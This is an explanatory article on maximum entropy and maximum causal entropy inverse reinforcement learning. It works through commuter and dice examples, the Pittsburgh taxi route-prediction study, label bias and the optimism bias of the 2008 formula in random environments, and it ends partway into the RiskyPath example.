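# Maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning

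## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why does it need a rule for breaking ties?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical description of what someone is trying to achieve, from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. The first maximum entropy IRL method dates from 2008, and a second, suited to environments that involve chance, dates from 2010. Both rely on a rule for choosing among the many accounts of behaviour that fit the same demonstrations equally well.

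Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated the basic problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had in mind teaching a machine a skill and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, trace the name back to Russell in 1998 and the related term "inverse optimal control" to Kalman in 1964.

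Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in practice because people often find a task easier to do than to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and a mild preference for the middle lane, among other things. Someone who drives well may still be unable to say how much weight each of these gets, so engineers tend to adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Replaying the driver's recorded path would not work, because the traffic is different every time.

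### The road network as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $p_0(s)$ over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward $r(s,a)$, a horizon $T$ (the number of steps, possibly infinite) and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

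A commuter's trip can be modelled with three states: home, a junction halfway, and work. At home and again at the junction, the commuter can take either the motorway or the back streets, and each leg is two miles long on either road. Transitions are certain, but if a bridge on the back streets sometimes closed, $P$ would split the probability between getting through and not getting through.

A policy $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state at step $t$. A trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$ is one run from start to end, in this case one morning's drive. A policy produces a trajectory with probability

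$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away contributes about a third of its undiscounted value. The commute ends after two steps, so we can set $\gamma = 1$. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

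In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the real road network around Pittsburgh in the same way, as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, the possible transitions at intersections. The destination is a state where the driver stays and incurs no further cost.

IRL starts from an MDP with the reward missing and a set of demonstrated trajectories in its place.

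### Many rewards, many policies

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) call standard IRL ill-posed for this reason in *Maximum Margin Planning*. Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many rewards that fit the same behaviour. A commuter who takes the motorway on both legs every day is behaving optimally if the reward is −1 per motorway mile and −2 per street mile, but also if a street mile's reward is −1.01, or if motorway miles have a positive reward. Ng and Russell broke ties by choosing, among the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, one with further desirable properties, as described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

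Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate well without settling the question. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$. Here $\phi$ is a vector of measurements, such as motorway miles and street miles, and the reward weights $\theta$ are unknown. The feature expectations of a policy are the average discounted totals of those measurements along its trajectories:

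$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

If a policy $\pi$ has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator $E$, it earns the same expected return, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \theta^\top \mu(\pi),$$

$$\mu(\pi) = \mu(E) \;\Rightarrow\; \theta^\top \mu(\pi) = \theta^\top \mu(E) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

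The result holds for every $\theta$, including the true one, so the imitator doesn't need to know which $\theta$ is true. The match also doesn't have to be exact. If the two vectors of feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other and $\theta$ has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most $\epsilon$. This matters because the learner can only estimate $\mu(E)$ from a finite number of demonstrations. But the argument depends on the reward being linear in the features. If the commuter also cares about something that no feature records, a matching policy can do worse than the commuter. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss from their algorithm grows at most in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss.

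Matching feature expectations also leaves behaviour ambiguous. Say the commuter averages two motorway miles and two street miles a day. Always taking the motorway first and the streets second gives that average, and so does always doing the reverse. So does taking the motorway with probability $p$ at home and $1-p$ at the junction, for any $p$. Abbeel and Ng also allow mixtures of policies, in which one random draw at the start of the trip picks the policy for the whole trip. A coin toss at home between "motorway all the way" and "streets all the way" also averages two miles of each.

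All these commuters earn the same return under any linear reward, but they behave differently. Under the coin-toss mixture, a commuter who has reached the junction by motorway is certain to take the motorway next, while under the first policy on the list the same commuter is certain to take the streets. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has no rule for choosing between the two. It repeatedly looks for a reward under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far, computes the optimal policy for that reward, and adds it to the collection. Once no reward lets the demonstrator beat them all by more than $\epsilon$, it can mix the collected policies to come close to the demonstrator's feature expectations. The resulting mixture depends on which policies the search happened to find. This is harmless if a robot only has to perform as well as its teacher, but it is a serious problem if the goal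 is to predict what the teacher will do.

### Demonstrations that no reward makes optimal

Another approach is to insist on a single reward that makes the demonstrations clearly best. Ratliff and colleagues do this with maximum margin planning. It searches for small weights $\theta$ under which each demonstrated trajectory $\tau_i$ beats every alternative $\tau$ by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is:

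$$\theta^\top f(\tau_i) + \zeta_i \;\ge\; \theta^\top f(\tau) + L_i(\tau) \quad \text{for all } \tau.$$

Here $f(\tau)$ is the feature total of a trajectory, $L_i(\tau)$ is a loss that measures how far the trajectory departs from the demonstration, and $\zeta_i$ is a slack variable that allows the condition to be violated with a penalty. The margin rules out the zero reward as a penalty-free solution, since $\theta = 0$ gives every trajectory the same reward.

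The difficulty arises when the demonstrator is inconsistent. Suppose the commuter takes the motorway all the way on Monday and the streets all the way on Tuesday, and the loss is the number of legs on which two routes differ. Without slack, Monday's condition requires the motorway route's reward to exceed the street route's by at least 2, and Tuesday's requires the reverse. Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \ge 4$, so no reward satisfies both. Slack makes the problem solvable, but near $\theta = 0$ any shift of the weights in favour of the motorway reduces Monday's violation by exactly as much as it increases Tuesday's. The preference for small weights therefore makes the solution $\theta = 0$, the reward that the margin was meant to exclude.

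Under the weaker requirement that both routes tie for best, the two kinds of mile must have equal weights, and then all four routes tie. If on Wednesday the commuter takes the motorway route but misses a turning and drives two extra street miles, only the all-zero reward makes all three trips optimal.

Ziebart and colleagues report that such cases arise "quite frequently" because the demonstrator may be imperfect or the model may lack something the demonstrator could see. For example, a sensible commuter's detour around a traffic jam would seem erratic under a model that has no traffic data. They also point out that maximum margin planning can predict a path but cannot assign it a probability.

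Ratliff and colleagues raised a reasonable objection to feature matching. Matching feature expectations means performing near-optimally under every linear reward at once, and they consider it a strong assumption that this is possible. Their own method has the weaker aim of reproducing the demonstrated behavior, and it takes no position on whether a true reward exists. It also learns from many maps with different starts and goals. In one experiment with satellite images, a single example path trained the planner to keep to the road on terrain it had not seen, and a different example trained it to hide among the trees. The method returns a single best path, which is enough for a planner that needs one good path but is a problem for forecasting people, who do not always take the same path.

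### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

A probability distribution over routes can account for a driver who takes one route on Monday and another on Tuesday. Many distributions match the observed averages, so Ziebart and colleagues used information theory to choose among them.

The Shannon entropy of a distribution $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x),$$

the expected value of minus the log probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A commuter who always drives the same route has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss between two routes has 1 bit, and an even spread over all four has 2, the most that four options allow. Higher entropy means a less committed distribution.

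In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes based a general rule of inference on entropy, as *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* recounts. The rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those consistent with what one knows. Any other choice would build in a preference that the information does not support.

His best-known illustration comes from lectures at Brandeis in 1962, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* sets it out. Somebody has rolled a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5. What probability should each face have on the next roll? A die that shows only fours and fives, half the time each, has the right average. So does one that shows only threes and sixes. Both have an entropy of 1 bit, and both exclude four faces on no evidence. The maximum entropy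 answer keeps all six faces in play:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The distribution's entropy is about 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die. Each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot, so the probabilities grow exponentially with the number of spots. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, gives the general result that when the known facts are averages of several functions, the maximum entropy distribution is the exponential of a weighted sum of those functions, divided by a normalising constant. The maximum entropy distribution over trajectories with known feature expectations has the same form.

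A second quantity measures how far one distribution departs from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $p$ from a reference distribution $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. *Probably Random* interprets it using dice. Over a large number $N$ of rolls, the probability that a die with true probabilities $q$ produces the frequencies $p$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-N D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \| q)}$, where the divergence uses natural logarithms. The die in the table has a divergence of 0.178 from a fair one, so the formula gives a probability of about 2 in 100 million that 100 rolls of a fair die would match its frequencies. When $q$ is uniform over $n$ outcomes, the divergence equals $\log n - H(p)$, so maximising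 entropy is the same as staying as close to uniform as the known averages permit.

Jaynes acknowledged that the principle has limits. It reliably predicts only quantities on which the resulting distribution is sharply peaked. The die's distribution is not sharply peaked, since even the most probable face comes up barely a third of the time. With continuous quantities, the answer can change with the choice of units or coordinates, unless a further principle fixes them. Jaynes also argued that the method is most useful where observed frequencies disagree with it. For the commuter with two miles of each road, the method assigns equal probability to the four routes and a probability of one half to each choice at the junction. If the commuter turns out to take the motorway first every day, something other than mileage is affecting the choice, perhaps a school on the first stretch of streets, and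 the feature list needs another entry.

The maximum entropy principle selects a distribution over behaviour, whereas Bayesian IRL puts probabilities on reward functions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the Bayesian approach keeps every reward compatible with the demonstrations but is hard to scale beyond small problems. Under the maximum entropy principle, the zero reward predicts an even spread over routes, so it is now a very poor fit for a commuter who never leaves the motorway. The principle still does not make the reward unique. Every route in the example is four miles long, so rewards of −1 per mile on both roads, −5 per mile on both roads and zero all predict the same even spread, and we could not tell them apart however many mornings we observed on this network.

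## How does maximum entropy choose among trajectories?

Ziebart and colleagues applied Jaynes's principle to whole trajectories. In a deterministic environment the starting state and the actions fix everything that happens, so a probability for each possible trajectory describes a driver's behaviour completely. Among the distributions that match the demonstrator's feature expectations, the method picks the one with the highest Shannon entropy:

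$$\max_P\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \mu(E), \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

As before, $f(\tau)$ is a trajectory's feature total and $\mu(E)$ is the demonstrator's average.

Lagrange multipliers turn this constrained problem into an unconstrained one. Each constraint gets a multiplier: $\theta$ for the features, with one number per feature, and $\lambda$ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. The function to work with is then

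$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + \theta^\top\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) - \mu(E)\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ is zero:

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta^\top f(\tau) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $P(\tau)$ gives $e^{\lambda - 1}$ times $e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}$. The first factor is the same for every trajectory, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1, and we can write it as $1/Z(\theta)$:

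$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta^\top f(\tau')}.$$

The normalising sum $Z$ is called the partition function. In a network with loops, it has infinitely many terms and can diverge. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so no other distribution that satisfies the constraints has equally high entropy.

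The exponent $\theta^\top f(\tau)$ is the trajectory's reward under the linear model, with the multipliers as reward weights. The exponential form comes from maximizing entropy while matching the feature averages, not from an assumption that drivers choose routes in proportion to exponentiated reward. Two trajectories with the same reward have the same probability, and a trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable. The scale of the reward therefore matters, unlike in a model of perfectly optimal behaviour. Doubling every weight doesn't change which routes are best, but it gives them a larger share of the trips.

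For random environments, the 2008 method multiplies the expression by the transition probabilities, which is an approximation with problems of its own.

### Three routes with different numbers of left turns

Suppose a driver has three routes that differ only in having zero, one or two left turns, and the recorded trips average half a left turn. With $x = e^\theta$, the three routes have weights $1$, $x$ and $x^2$, and matching the average requires

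$$\frac{x + 2x^2}{1 + x + x^2} = 0.5 \;\Rightarrow\; 3x^2 + x - 1 = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x = \frac{\sqrt{13}-1}{6} \approx 0.434.$$

So $\theta = \log x \approx -0.834$. Each left turn multiplies a route's probability by 0.434, and the three probabilities are about 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. This distribution has an entropy of 1.30 bits. An even split between the first two routes also averages half a left turn, but its entropy is only 1 bit. Putting three quarters of the probability on the first route and one quarter on the third gives the same average, with an entropy of 0.81 bits.

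The driver may have split their trips evenly between the first two routes and never used the third. The model still gives the third route a probability of 11.6%, because it is fitted only to the average number of left turns and not to how often the driver used each route. Whether that probability is reasonable or a mistake depends on how many trips we have seen.

The opposite problem arises if the recorded trips contain no left turns. No finite $\theta$ matches the average, so the learner pushes $\theta$ towards minus infinity. This can easily happen with a rare feature and a small sample. One remedy is to match the averages only to within a tolerance. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the absolute size of each weight. With a tolerance of 0.1, the driver with no left turns gets $\theta \approx -2.38$, and the driver who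 averages half a left turn gets $-0.64$ instead of $-0.834$.

With many features there is no formula for $\theta$, so the learner improves it step by step. The direction of each step is the gap between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the model's:

$$\nabla_\theta = \mu(E) - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, f(\tau),$$

which is also the gradient of the demonstrations' average log probability. Starting at $\theta = 0$, the three routes are equally likely and the model averages one left turn, half a turn too many. A step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to $-0.5$, where the average is 0.68. The next step moves it to $-0.68$, where the average is 0.58, and further steps approach $-0.834$. Because the problem is convex, the learner can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

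### Computing the averages without listing every route

The sum over trajectories is hard to compute. A network with two choices at each of 30 junctions in a row has about a billion routes, and the learner must recompute the sum each time $\theta$ changes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the trajectories by working with states. If the features belong to states and $D_s$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, the model's feature expectations are $\sum_s D_s\, \phi(s)$. Computing $D_s$ takes two passes over the network.

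The backward pass starts at the destination and works towards the origin. Let $Z(s)$ be the sum of exponentiated rewards over all routes from $s$ to the destination. Every such route begins with some action $a$ that leads to a next state $s'$, so

$$Z(s) = \sum_a e^{r_\theta(s,a)}\, Z(s'), \qquad Z(\text{destination}) = 1.$$

The share of $Z(s)$ that comes from routes beginning with $a$ is the probability of taking $a$:

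$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(s,a)}\, Z(s')}{Z(s)}.$$

When we multiply these action probabilities along a route, each intermediate $Z$ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The product is the exponential of the route's reward divided by $Z$ at the origin, which is the maximum entropy distribution again.

The forward pass starts with probability 1 at the origin and uses the action probabilities to move it through the network. $D_s$ is the total probability that state $s$ receives over all steps. One round of either pass visits each transition once, so it takes about 900,000 small calculations on the Pittsburgh network.

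The pseudocode in the 2008 paper differs slightly from this description and gives only approximate visit counts for trajectories of limited length. It starts with $Z = 1$ at every state, repeats the recursion a fixed number of times, and then uses the final action probabilities at every step of the forward pass. But the correct probabilities for these trajectories depend on how many steps are left.

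A small example shows the error. At each step, a driver in a car park can either stay or leave for the street, and a driver in the street remains there. All rewards are zero, and every trajectory starts in the car park and lasts two steps. The three possible trajectories (stay twice, stay and then leave, leave at once) should therefore each have probability 1/3. After two rounds of the recursion, $Z$ is 3 for the car park, and 2 of that comes from staying, so the probability of staying is 2/3. This is correct for the first step, but the pseudocode uses 2/3 again for the second, where the probability should be 1/2. The three trajectories get probabilities of 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9, and the expected number of visits to the car park is 2.11 instead of 2. The learner would then adjust the reward to remove a mismatch caused only by the error in the calculation.

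For trips that end at a destination, the error shrinks as the number of rounds grows, provided that the recursion converges. Ziebart and colleagues say they use a large fixed horizon to approximate an infinite one. Demonstrations that stop after a limited number of steps need an exact method. Other published algorithms and implementations are also approximate.

An exact method keeps separate totals for each step. Let $\alpha_t(s)$ be the total weight of all the ways to reach $s$ in $t$ steps, and let $\beta_k(s)$ be the total weight of all the ways to continue from $s$ for $k$ more. For trajectories of length $L$, the probability of being in $s$ at step $t$ is

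$$\Pr(s_t = s) = \frac{\alpha_t(s)\,\beta_{L-t}(s)}{Z_L},$$

where $Z_L$ is the total weight of all trajectories of that length. In the car park example this gives 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for the three moments, which add up to the correct 2 visits.

Real demonstrations vary in length, and repeating the calculation for every length up to $L$ takes time proportional to $L^2$. We can reduce this to time proportional to $L$ by adding a dummy state with zero reward, where every finished trajectory stays until step $L$. All the padded trajectories then have the same length and keep their original rewards, so a single forward and backward pass covers them all. In experiments, the exact calculation improved reward learning compared with approximate calculations, and it scaled to a large real-world dataset for forecasting drivers' behaviour.

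### Label bias

A simpler way to make a planner's choices random is to compute $Q^*(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$. This rule, a softmax over optimal action values, was already in use in Bayesian IRL. It closely resembles the maximum entropy model but can give quite different probabilities for whole routes.

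Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch and then split, while route 3 is separate from the start. The driver at A has two actions, and the best route after either one has the same value, so the softmax rule gives each action a probability of 50%. Route 3 therefore has a probability of 50%, while routes 1 and 2 have 25% each because they share the same first action.

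In the maximum entropy model, each route gets one third of the probability. The backward pass produces this by giving the shared road two thirds of the probability at A, since two routes use that road and only one uses the other. The softmax rule also gives a different distribution over routes for the return trip from B to A, although the roads are the same. For instance, if all three routes leave B by separate roads, each gets one third on the way back.

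This effect is known as label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence. Under the softmax rule, a route competes only with the alternatives at each junction, so a route through an area with many branches loses probability at every one of them. Label bias can even make a worse route the most probable. Suppose routes 1 and 2 each have a reward of −1 and route 3 has a reward of −1.5. The softmax rule gives routes 1 and 2 about 31% each and route 3 about 38%. The maximum entropy model gives routes 1 and 2 about 38% each and route 3 about 23%.

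Learning is also harder under the softmax rule, because its likelihood is not convex in the reward weights. In a later review of the method, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues count this among the rule's main weaknesses, along with the lack of any guarantee that the learned behaviour earns as much reward as the demonstrator's.

### The Pittsburgh taxi study

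To test the method, Ziebart and colleagues gave GPS loggers to 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks. The loggers recorded over 100,000 miles and more than 3,000 hours of driving. The researchers fitted the noisy positions to their model of the road network and split the record wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 80% (7,403 trips).

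A route's 22 features were the miles driven on roads of each type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. The researchers assumed that the drivers' preferences did not depend on their destination, so they could learn one set of weights for the whole group from trips to different places. They also limited the model to a fixed set of reasonably good routes, which made learning faster and excluded most routes that go round in circles.

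Each method received the origin and destination of a test trip and had to predict the route:

| Method | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Softmax over optimal action values, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Same weights, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
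| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that their model's improvement over the others is statistically significant on every measure, but the size of the improvement varies. MaxEnt IRL matched 6.4 percentage points more of the distance than the fastest route did, but only 1.5 points more than the softmax model. The most probable route under MaxEnt IRL is the route with the highest reward, so the distance column tests the learned weights and provides little evidence about the shape of the distribution. The fairest comparison for the weights is with the lowest-cost route under the softmax model's weights, which reduces the advantage to about one point.

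The log probability does test the distribution, and here the gap is bigger. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 1.06 means MaxEnt IRL gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability on a typical trip. The paper's text describes these trips as the training set, but the caption of its table describes them as withheld. If they were training trips, this column shows how well the model fits the data rather than how well it predicts.

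If we scale the learned weights so that interstate driving corresponds to 65 miles per hour, we can read them as penalties in seconds. The model also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discouraged routes made up of many short roads. The weights apply to kinds of road rather than particular streets, so they could in principle be used in another city, but the study did not test this. Its training and test trips came from the same drivers in the same area.

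Even the best method missed more than a tenth of the route on nearly half of the trips. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) looked at how much of this variation comes from circumstances that the 22 features leave out. They asked 21 students which route they would take between familiar places in six situations, such as the morning rush hour and just after snowfall. For the trip the students knew best, no more than 8 preferred the same route in any situation, and only 6 students chose the same route every time. Four commercial mapping services recommended three different routes for the same trip.

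The companion study therefore added features for the time of day, the day of the week and live traffic reports, as well as a separate feature for each road segment. It also reversed the split, training on 80% of the trips and testing on 20%. The model matched 82.6% of the distance overall, and at least 90% of the distance on 61.0% of trips. The fastest route matched 72.5% of the distance, almost the same as in the first study, so the test trips were probably about as hard to predict. The improvement probably comes from the extra features and training data, though the study does not separate their effects for this task.

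It does isolate the effect of context in predicting a driver's next turn when the destination is known. Over 55,725 decisions, the model was right 91.0% of the time without the time and traffic features and 93.2% of the time with them. The best Markov model, which predicts a turn from what drivers previously did at the same junction after arriving by the same roads, reached 86.2%. Giving such a model a longer history or a more precise destination eventually made it less accurate, because fewer past trips matched the case exactly. MaxEnt IRL avoids this problem because a driver's choice at one junction helps estimate the cost of a kind of road, and that estimate applies everywhere.

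### Inferring where a driver is going

A model that gives probabilities for routes can also be run in reverse to infer a destination. Suppose a driver has gone from A to B along some path and we want the probability of each possible destination $g$. The probability of starting with that path on the way to $g$ is the path's own exponentiated reward, times the sum over all ways of finishing from B, divided by the sum over all routes from A. The path's own reward is the same for every destination and cancels, so Bayes' theorem gives

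$$P(g \mid \text{path from A to B}) \;\propto\; \frac{Z(B \to g)}{Z(A \to g)}\, P(g),$$

where $P(g)$ is the prior probability of the destination.

The ratio measures how much closer the driver has come to $g$. For example, suppose two equally likely destinations lie east and west of A, each reached by a single road at a cost of 10. After the driver has gone west at a cost of 3, the western destination is 7 away and the eastern one is 13 away. The ratios are $e^{3}$ and $e^{-3}$, and the probability of the western destination is 99.75%. If both destinations lie to the west, their ratios are nearly equal, so their relative probabilities depend mainly on the prior. Ziebart and colleagues show this on a map of Pittsburgh, where a westward path rules out three eastern destinations and the probability is split between the other two according to the prior.

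Ziebart and colleagues tried a harder version in the companion study, with 1,881 withheld trips and no complete list of possible destinations. They compared their model with a Markov model and with Predestination, a system by Krumm and Horvitz that divides the map into squares and assumes that people drive efficiently towards their goal. The errors below are in kilometres. For the other two methods, each figure comes from the variant that did best at that point of the trip.

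| Share of trip completed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt IRL, average over destinations | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |
| Predestination | 7.74 | 7.26 | 5.17 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Markov model | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 6.94 | 6.40 |

MaxEnt IRL was clearly better than Predestination early in the trip, and the two were about level from 40% to 80% of the way through. The early advantage depends on averaging over the possible destinations. When the researchers used only the most probable destination, the error after 10% of the trip rose to 11.18 kilometres, which was higher than the best Markov model's error. Both methods used the same prior, which was simpler than the one in the original Predestination system, so the comparison may understate how well that system performs.

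In a later review, Ziebart and colleagues also test the approach outside driving, on diaries from 12,248 people in the American Time-Use Survey. The models predicted a person's activities over a day, sorted into 18 broad classes such as sleep or work. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode a day, with fewer bits meaning better predictions. The maximum entropy model needed 118.3 bits and an ordinary Markov model 122.6. The difference is small, and the maximum entropy model also used the time of day and each person's age and gender, which may explain all of it.

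## What goes wrong when the environment is random?

On the Pittsburgh road network, a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. In many other settings, the same action can lead to different states. A distribution over trajectories in those settings describes both the demonstrator's choices and the environment's chance events, but the demonstrator controls only the choices.

Suppose a commuter can take the motorway, which always returns 1, or a street route over a bridge, which returns 3 if the bridge is open and −3 if it is closed. The bridge is open half the time, and the commuter finds out only on reaching it. The bridge route has an expected return of 0, so the motorway is the better choice.

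### The 2008 approximation

To extend their model to random environments, Ziebart and colleagues imagined settling every chance event in advance. Let $o$ be one complete draw, which specifies the next state for every action. Given $o$, the environment is deterministic, so the exponential formula applies to the trajectories compatible with $o$, with a partition function $Z(\theta, o)$ of its own. Averaging over the draws gives

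$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{o \text{ compatible with } \tau} P(o)\, \frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta, o)}.$$

This sum is usually too large to compute, since the number of draws grows exponentially with the number of chance events. The 2008 paper therefore assumes that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that $Z$ is the same for every draw. A constant $Z$ comes out of the sum, and the probabilities of the compatible draws add up to the product of the transition probabilities along the trajectory:

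$$P(\tau \mid \theta) \approx \frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The bridge example is small enough to check both formulas by hand. If the draw is "open", $Z = e^1 + e^3 \approx 22.8$, and if it is "closed", $Z = e^1 + e^{-3} \approx 2.77$. The two values differ by a factor of about eight, so the assumption fails badly here.

The formula before the approximation is already odd. It has the commuter taking the bridge route 88% of the time when the draw is "open" and 1.8% of the time when it is "closed", although the commuter can't know the draw when choosing. Overall that comes to 45%. Treating $Z$ as constant then gives extra weight to draws with a large $Z$, which are the lucky ones, and the probability of taking the bridge route rises to

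$$\frac{\tfrac12(e^3 + e^{-3})}{\tfrac12(e^3 + e^{-3}) + e^1} = \frac{10.07}{12.79} \approx 0.79.$$

When an action is the last one, as it is here, the causal form of 2010 values it by its expected return, so the bridge route has a probability of $e^0/(e^0 + e^1) \approx 0.27$.

### Entropy that comes from the environment

One common explanation for such risk-taking is that the method maximises the wrong entropy. Gleave and Toyer show that the Shannon entropy of whole trajectories splits into two parts. Leaving out discounting and the starting state, it is

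$$H(\tau) = \sum_t H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t) + \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_t).$$

The first sum measures how random the environment is under the actions taken, and the second measures how random the actions are. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with uncertain outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are good.

We can isolate this effect by setting every reward to zero. Suppose action A leads to one of two states with equal probability, and action B always leads to the same state. If a demonstrator takes A with probability $p$, the entropy of the trajectory distribution, in bits, is $H(p) + p$, because each use of A adds one bit from the environment. The maximum is at $p = 2/3$, where all three trajectories are equally likely. With eight equally likely outcomes instead of two, A would get probability 8/9, even though nothing in the demonstrations supports this preference.

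But the 2008 formula for random environments does not have this bias, because its transition probabilities cancel the advantage of having more outcomes. With zero rewards, A's two trajectories have weights of 1/2 each and B's single trajectory has a weight of 1, so each action gets a probability of one half.

People often confuse this bias with the one the formula does have. For example, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute a risk-seeking bias to Shannon entropy including the randomness of transitions. That explanation is correct for a method that maximises trajectory entropy in a random environment, but it cannot explain why the 2008 formula gives the bridge route a probability of 79%.

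### Optimism about chance

The explanation lies in how the formula values an action. Adding up the weights of all trajectories that begin with an action gives the expected exponential of the return $R$, so the action's effective value is

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{R}\big] \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathbb{E}[R].$$

The effective value of a route with random return $R$ is $\log \mathbb{E}[e^R]$. The exponential magnifies good outcomes far more than bad ones, so the effective value is never smaller than the expected return $\mathbb{E}[R]$, and it is larger whenever the return is uncertain. The bridge route has an expected return of 0 but an effective value of $\log 10.07 \approx 2.31$.

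The formula also distorts the probability that the bridge is open, which is actually 50% regardless of what the commuter wants. Among the trajectories that use the bridge route, those with an open bridge have a weight of $e^3$ and those with a closed bridge $e^{-3}$, so the model gives the bridge a 99.75% probability of being open.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes this as an agent who chooses the next state but receives a penalty equal to the log of its probability. For the open bridge, the penalty is $\log \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$, and $3 - 0.69$ gives 2.31 again.

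The table compares the models on both tests. The model in the second row maximises reward plus trajectory entropy but keeps the true transition probabilities, so its results show the entropy bias alone.

| Model | Takes action A when all rewards are zero | Takes the bridge route | Bridge open when taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal form of 2010 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| Trajectory entropy with true chances | 67% | 42% | 50% |
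| 2008 formula before the approximation | 50% | 45% | 98% |
| 2008 formula after the approximation | 50% | 79% | 99.75% |

The stakes can be much higher than in the bridge example. Gleave and Toyer use an example called RiskyPath, which they simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can take a two-step path that always reaches a goal worth 1, or a one-step shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100.

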